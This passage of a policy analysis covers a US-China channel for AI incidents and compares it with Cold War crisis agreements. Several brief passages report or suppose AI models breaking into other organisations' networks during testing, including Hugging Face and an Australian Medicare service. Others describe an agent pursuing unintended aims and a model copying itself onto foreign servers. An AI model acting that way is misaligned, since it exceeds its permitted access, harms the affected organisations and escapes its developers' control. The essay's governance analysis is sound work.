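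A warning can also slow a race if it convinces both sides that the danger is real. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a common risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. An honest report of a near disaster could thus prompt an agreement on AI, as the Cuban missile crisis prompted the hotline, although neither side could be sure that the other had slowed down.

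To deal with the race itself, governments would need limits and a way to check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats better communication as an early stage. The United States and China would later negotiate a ban on training above a set threshold, along with monitoring of chip production and use. Such an agreement would be much closer to SALT than to the hotline. The country in the lead would give up more, both would have to accept some form of inspection, and each would have good reason to hold out for better terms.

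### What rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the second statement in detail. It considers four ways joint safety research could backfire: making AI more capable everywhere, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing national secrets, or giving the rival an opportunity for sabotage. It then assesses four areas of research for these risks.

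| Area | What rivals might work on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a partner builds in a hidden flaw |
| Protocols | Common definitions, incident standards, safety procedures | States push standards that favor their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Testing software, shared computers | Partners use the same tools to build stronger models, or tamper with them |
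| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Test methods help a rival improve its model; tests of dangerous abilities expose secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They based this view on analysis, without testing any exchange between rivals, and didn't assess the specific benefits of each area. Their view is still encouraging for the 2026 proposals, because standards for AI incidents count as protocols.

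However, filling in an incident report is much riskier than agreeing on a form for one. Suppose an American company reports that its model escaped from a test by finding an unknown flaw in a common operating system. The report would alert Chinese engineers to the flaw, but it would also reveal that the American model can find such flaws, and Chinese hackers could exploit this one until everyone had installed a repair. In 1971, by contrast, a government could report a nuclear accident without saying much about how the warhead worked.

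*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. It lists "risk evaluations" among the subjects suitable for cooperation and cites Bucknall and colleagues, although they put evaluations among the subjects on which rivals would find it harder to cooperate. The two views are compatible if rivals limit evaluations to harmless subjects, such as whether a model gives false answers. The comparison is less convincing for military AI, because military rivals, unlike aircraft makers, have to worry that making the other side's systems safer will help it attack them.

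Participants in the 2023 workshop thought rivals could share safety research because it was separate from research on performance. That is true of some work, such as labels for AI-generated images. But Bucknall and colleagues point to a training method that improved both safety and performance. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. They also mention the instruction to "think step by step", which testers use to find out what a model can do and which makes the model better at many tasks.

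Horowitz and Scharre saw the same problem in weapons. An American description of good testing that helps China avoid accidents also helps it build weapons that work. Each government must decide whether a rival's unreliable weapons are more dangerous to it than reliable ones. American officials faced a similar choice over coded locks in 1962, although a lock does not make a warhead more accurate.

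### Keeping safety apart from the competition

Some features of AI make the third statement doubtful. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem", in which the same software can be used in civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI looks from the outside like one that doesn't. An agreement to limit military AI would therefore need very intrusive inspection. A notification agreement avoids most of this difficulty, because nobody has to count or find anything before sending a notice.

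Rivals can also use safety reports against each other in commercial disputes. Xiao recounts that in 2026 a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Meanwhile, American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. The two countries would probably do better to keep such complaints private, as the parties to the naval agreement did.

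Xiao suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. This would probably improve the atmosphere, but it would also tie the talks to the competition, because each meeting would give one side a reason to demand that the other delay a restriction. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that Beijing may ask for concessions in return for taking part. They think the best protection against such demands is for both governments to fear the same incidents about equally.

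People who favor talks disagree about which subject is easiest to keep separate from other disputes. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), choose military AI because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation and disagree about much else. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies in charge because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts. Beijing's record of breaking off military talks supports their view. Xiao would start with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI. That may be the easiest subject to agree on, but it would not reduce the danger of a clash between the two militaries.

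### Private developers, hidden incidents and speed

The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons covered by the 1971 agreement, and their own officers guarded them, but private companies build most advanced AI. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and researchers understand the systems while governments have the power to manage a crisis. If a company hides an incident from its government, the government can't notify a rival about it.

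Existing laws may not close this gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) finds that European and Californian rules mostly require a company to report only after harm has occurred. Under California's law, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thieves may have copied the weights many times. International health rules are stricter and require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

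Gomez and colleagues wrote their own criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Theft of model weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control by the developer qualify even before anyone is hurt. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. One alert concerned an autonomous agent that pursued aims its developers had not intended. Ten chosen cases can't show how often such criteria would miss a serious incident, but they show how much an incident's classification depends on definitions. They also show that notices are poorly suited to gradual harms, such as a chatbot slightly worsening the mental health of many users over months, because there is no single event to report.

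Nuclear accidents are easier to notice than AI accidents, and usually easier to trace, because an explosion is unmistakable and each government knows where its warheads are. An AI program can run on rented computers in several countries, and its owner may not know what it has done. The victim might therefore have to give the first notice, as in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, which had each side report unidentified objects on its warning systems. A useful channel would let a government ask whether a program belongs to the other side without making an accusation.

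The last difficulty is speed. Ruhl imagines an AI system abroad that gathers money on stock markets and tries to enter networks that control vital services, leaving the American and Chinese governments only minutes to respond. The existing telephone link between their defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. A better link would help, but software can do great damage in the minutes that even a hotline message takes. Companies and governments will therefore need their own means of stopping a runaway program, just as NORAD had to catch its own false alarms. A channel between governments can help in the hours afterward, when leaders decide whether to treat the incident as an attack.

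## The US-China channel for AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks on AI, which President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to six months earlier. The talks produced no agreement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology.

The two sides also seem to have come for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing AI risks. China saw them more as part of a broader effort to stabilize relations, much like earlier talks on climate change. A government that values talks mainly as a sign of good relations can also stop them to show that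 relations are bad, and China suspended the climate talks too after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine make that decision, so the statement matched existing practice, as Horowitz and Scharre had expected of such promises.

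The statement covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the warnings and analysis that leaders rely on to make it. The American nuclear policy of 2022 was broader, promising to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The difference matters because humans were in control throughout the false alarm of November 1979, and the danger came from what they saw on their screens.

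### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

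This time the two governments put AI safety in the hands of their trade negotiators, whose main job was to bargain over the competition between the two countries. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, saw the change as practical because the trade teams had met often and had the steadiest channel between the two governments. They also expected the AI talks to lean toward trade questions such as export controls.

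Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats. Bessent could make both the warning and the offer within two weeks because an alert system would not slow American development. The superpowers behaved in roughly the same way in 1963.

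Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit. The White House announced it late on Friday, 25 September, in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own list of results the next day. The passages on AI are almost identical. In both, the two governments establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

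The most visible difference is that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" or "SI", while the Chinese text, which Xinhua published in English, uses "AI" throughout. In AI research, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the White House uses the term to mean AI. Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is Trump's preferred name for the technology. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use it, but Chinese state media have not always done so. When Bessent spoke about the SI dialogue in November, Shi and Liu (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence in their Xinhua report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*.

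The governments also differed slightly on timing. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026". Neither difference looks serious, but they suggest that each government edited its own version. Neither has published a text that both signed, whereas the 1963 hotline had a signed memorandum with an annex that specified the number of teleprinters.

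It is too early to expect an equally detailed agreement on AI. In 1963, eleven weeks passed between the Soviet acceptance in April and the signing in June. By early December 2026, ten weeks had passed since the Washington summit.

### What the public statements leave open

A speech Bessent prepared for a dinner in New York on 10 November gives the fullest official description of the channel. The Treasury released the text the same day, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel would let either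 government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models.

China's public summary did not mention testing or human judgment, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. These may be American hopes rather than agreed topics. The report also summarizes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, he thinks, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

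Neither government has named the office that will send and receive the messages. Bessent and He cannot do it themselves, because an incident could happen at any hour. The choice matters more in Beijing, where few officials are authorized to speak for the government in a crisis. If China chooses an office that can only take a message and wait for instructions, a faster line will save little time.

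**Threshold.** "Serious" could mean many things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American AI systems get into other people's computers without permission 400 times a year, and that four of these cases involve Chinese computers. If Washington reported all 400, Chinese officials would get more than one notice a day, 99 percent of them unrelated to China, and might soon stop reading carefully. If Washington reported only confirmed damage in China, it would send at most four notices a year, but probably too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

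The American proposal of September, to report incidents that threaten national security, leaves a different gap. An American AI program that disrupted a Chinese port would threaten China's security but perhaps not America's. A workable threshold would have to account for how an incident might look to the other government, as Article 5 of the 1971 accidents agreement tried to do.

**Response.** No public agreement requires a government that receives a warning to take or refrain from any action. This could discourage governments from sending warnings. If an American model copied itself onto servers in China, Washington would want Beijing to shut the servers down, but Chinese engineers might prefer to keep the copy and study it. Cold War governments faced the same temptation. In 1974 the CIA secretly raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific instead of telling Moscow where it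 lay. A promise to delete escaped models would help, but the government that sent the warning would have no good way to check whether the promise was kept.

**Companies.** The two summit texts do not mention the companies that build and run most advanced models. Bessent's phrase about each government's "models" is clearest for models that a company runs on its own computers, and unclear for models that anyone can download. If a criminal in Brazil used an openly published Chinese model to attack an American bank, the Chinese government might know less about the attack than the bank did.

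### The competition around the channel

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the agreement on incidents did not end the dispute. The restrictions have at times been open to bargaining. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Because the same officials now handle trade and AI, either side could ask for a concession on chips in return for cooperation on safety. ABC News reported that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months.

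The two governments also disagree about rules for AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Washington had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. Xi, by contrast, used the November meetings in Shenzhen to call for coordination on AI safety.

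The channel fits between these positions because it doesn't restrict what either country may build. Bessent said in the New York speech that "our interests will not always coincide", and the dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

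### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, the two governments had still not announced a date for it. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting there would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that meeting, or talks among officials around the summit, as the exchange. No published result settles who will run the channel or what the governments will report through it.

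A missed or merged meeting would matter little in an ordinary dialogue, but it matters more here because an emergency channel depends on people who have dealt with each other before. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes that case in its title. The American and Soviet navies had seven years of practice when the invasion of Afghanistan tested their annual review.

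The table sets what is public about the channel beside the four Cold War agreements.

| Agreement | What triggers a message | Who sends it | Duty | Review | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Any emergency a leader thinks warrants it | Either head of government | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly; no duty to write or reply | None scheduled | Twenty messages in June 1967; about eleven episodes during the Cold War |
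| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | A nuclear accident or unexplained object that could lead to war; some planned launches | The weapon's owner, or the side whose sensors detect something | Notify at once; try to make the weapon harmless | Consultations if both agree | No publicly documented accident notice |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Dangerous conduct by a ship or aircraft; planned hazards at sea | The navy that complains, through its attaché; the side planning the hazard | Follow the rules of conduct; give warning of hazards | Every year | Regular complaints, some followed by changes in practice |
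| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | A planned missile launch; later, events listed in other treaties | The government planning the event | Send a notice in a fixed format | At least one meeting a year | About 1,800 treaty messages by the end of 1988 |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | An "AI incident", which neither government has publicly defined | Either government; offices not named | None published | None published for the channel; a separate dialogue | None known |

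The AI channel most resembles the hotline, which also left leaders free to decide when to write. But a hotline message came from a head of government about a crisis that both sides could already see. Only one company may know about an AI incident, so the AI channel needs a clear rule for when to send a message more than the hotline did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, two months before the summit, was not the only one. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their software had unexpectedly broken into other organizations' networks during internal testing (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*).

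Washington probably would not have used the channel if it had existed. Both the developer and the victim were American, and nobody had a reason to suspect an act of war. The test in the 1971 agreement was a risk of nuclear war, so the United States would have owed China no notice by that standard. It might have owed notice under Bessent's description, since this was a serious incident involving an American model.

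A notice could still have helped China. Chinese companies publish many of their models on Hugging Face, and they would have wanted to know quickly whether the intruders had altered any files. Washington could have kept the agents' methods secret by naming only the affected files and the time of the break-in, which is enough for a company to check its own models.

A test that reaches a foreign government's computers is a harder case, and this has already happened. OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. Australia is a US ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese health service instead, Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company and might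 well have assumed that an intelligence agency was behind it. The channel would be most useful in this situation if the company noticed the intrusion before the Chinese did, because an explanation is much less convincing after an accusation.

### The Chinese ship

The other case came closer to a military clash. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. The report was false, and an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to produce it. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September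 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The evidence comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, according to the CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Geo News, Slashdot and Biddle all repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently. Four sources are a reasonable basis for the main events, but they do not show how much of the error came from the chatbot and how much from the analyst's use of it.

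Biddle's headline claims too much, because boarding a merchant ship would have been a grave provocation but need not have started a war. In 1993, with no AI involved, American intelligence wrongly claimed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious and demanded an apology. It did not get one, but the dispute went no further. Biddle argues more convincingly that the public debate about rogue AI neglects ordinary errors under human supervision.

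A war over the ship would have been inadvertent. The Lima promise would not have prevented the boarding even if it had covered conventional weapons, because humans were making the decisions, although they relied on a false report.

The AI incident channel would not have helped before the boarding, either. The Americans did not yet know they had an AI incident. They thought they were dealing with a smuggler, and asking Beijing about the cargo might have warned him. Once they found the mistake and called off the operation, they had little reason to tell China. Reporting the near miss would have helped China prepare for the next one, but the US would also have had to admit how close it came to seizing a Chinese ship.

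The channel could have helped if the error had come to light an hour after the boarding instead of before it. Washington could then have told Beijing that the report was false, withdrawn its forces and offered to show how the mistake arose. But the message would have had to reach the Chinese navy and any warship near the freighter quickly, and trade officials are badly placed to send it. A direct line between commanders would work better, but the two militaries have not yet signed their memorandum on crisis communication. An AI channel could carry the technical explanation afterward, if the US military were willing to let a rival see how its analysts use chatbots.
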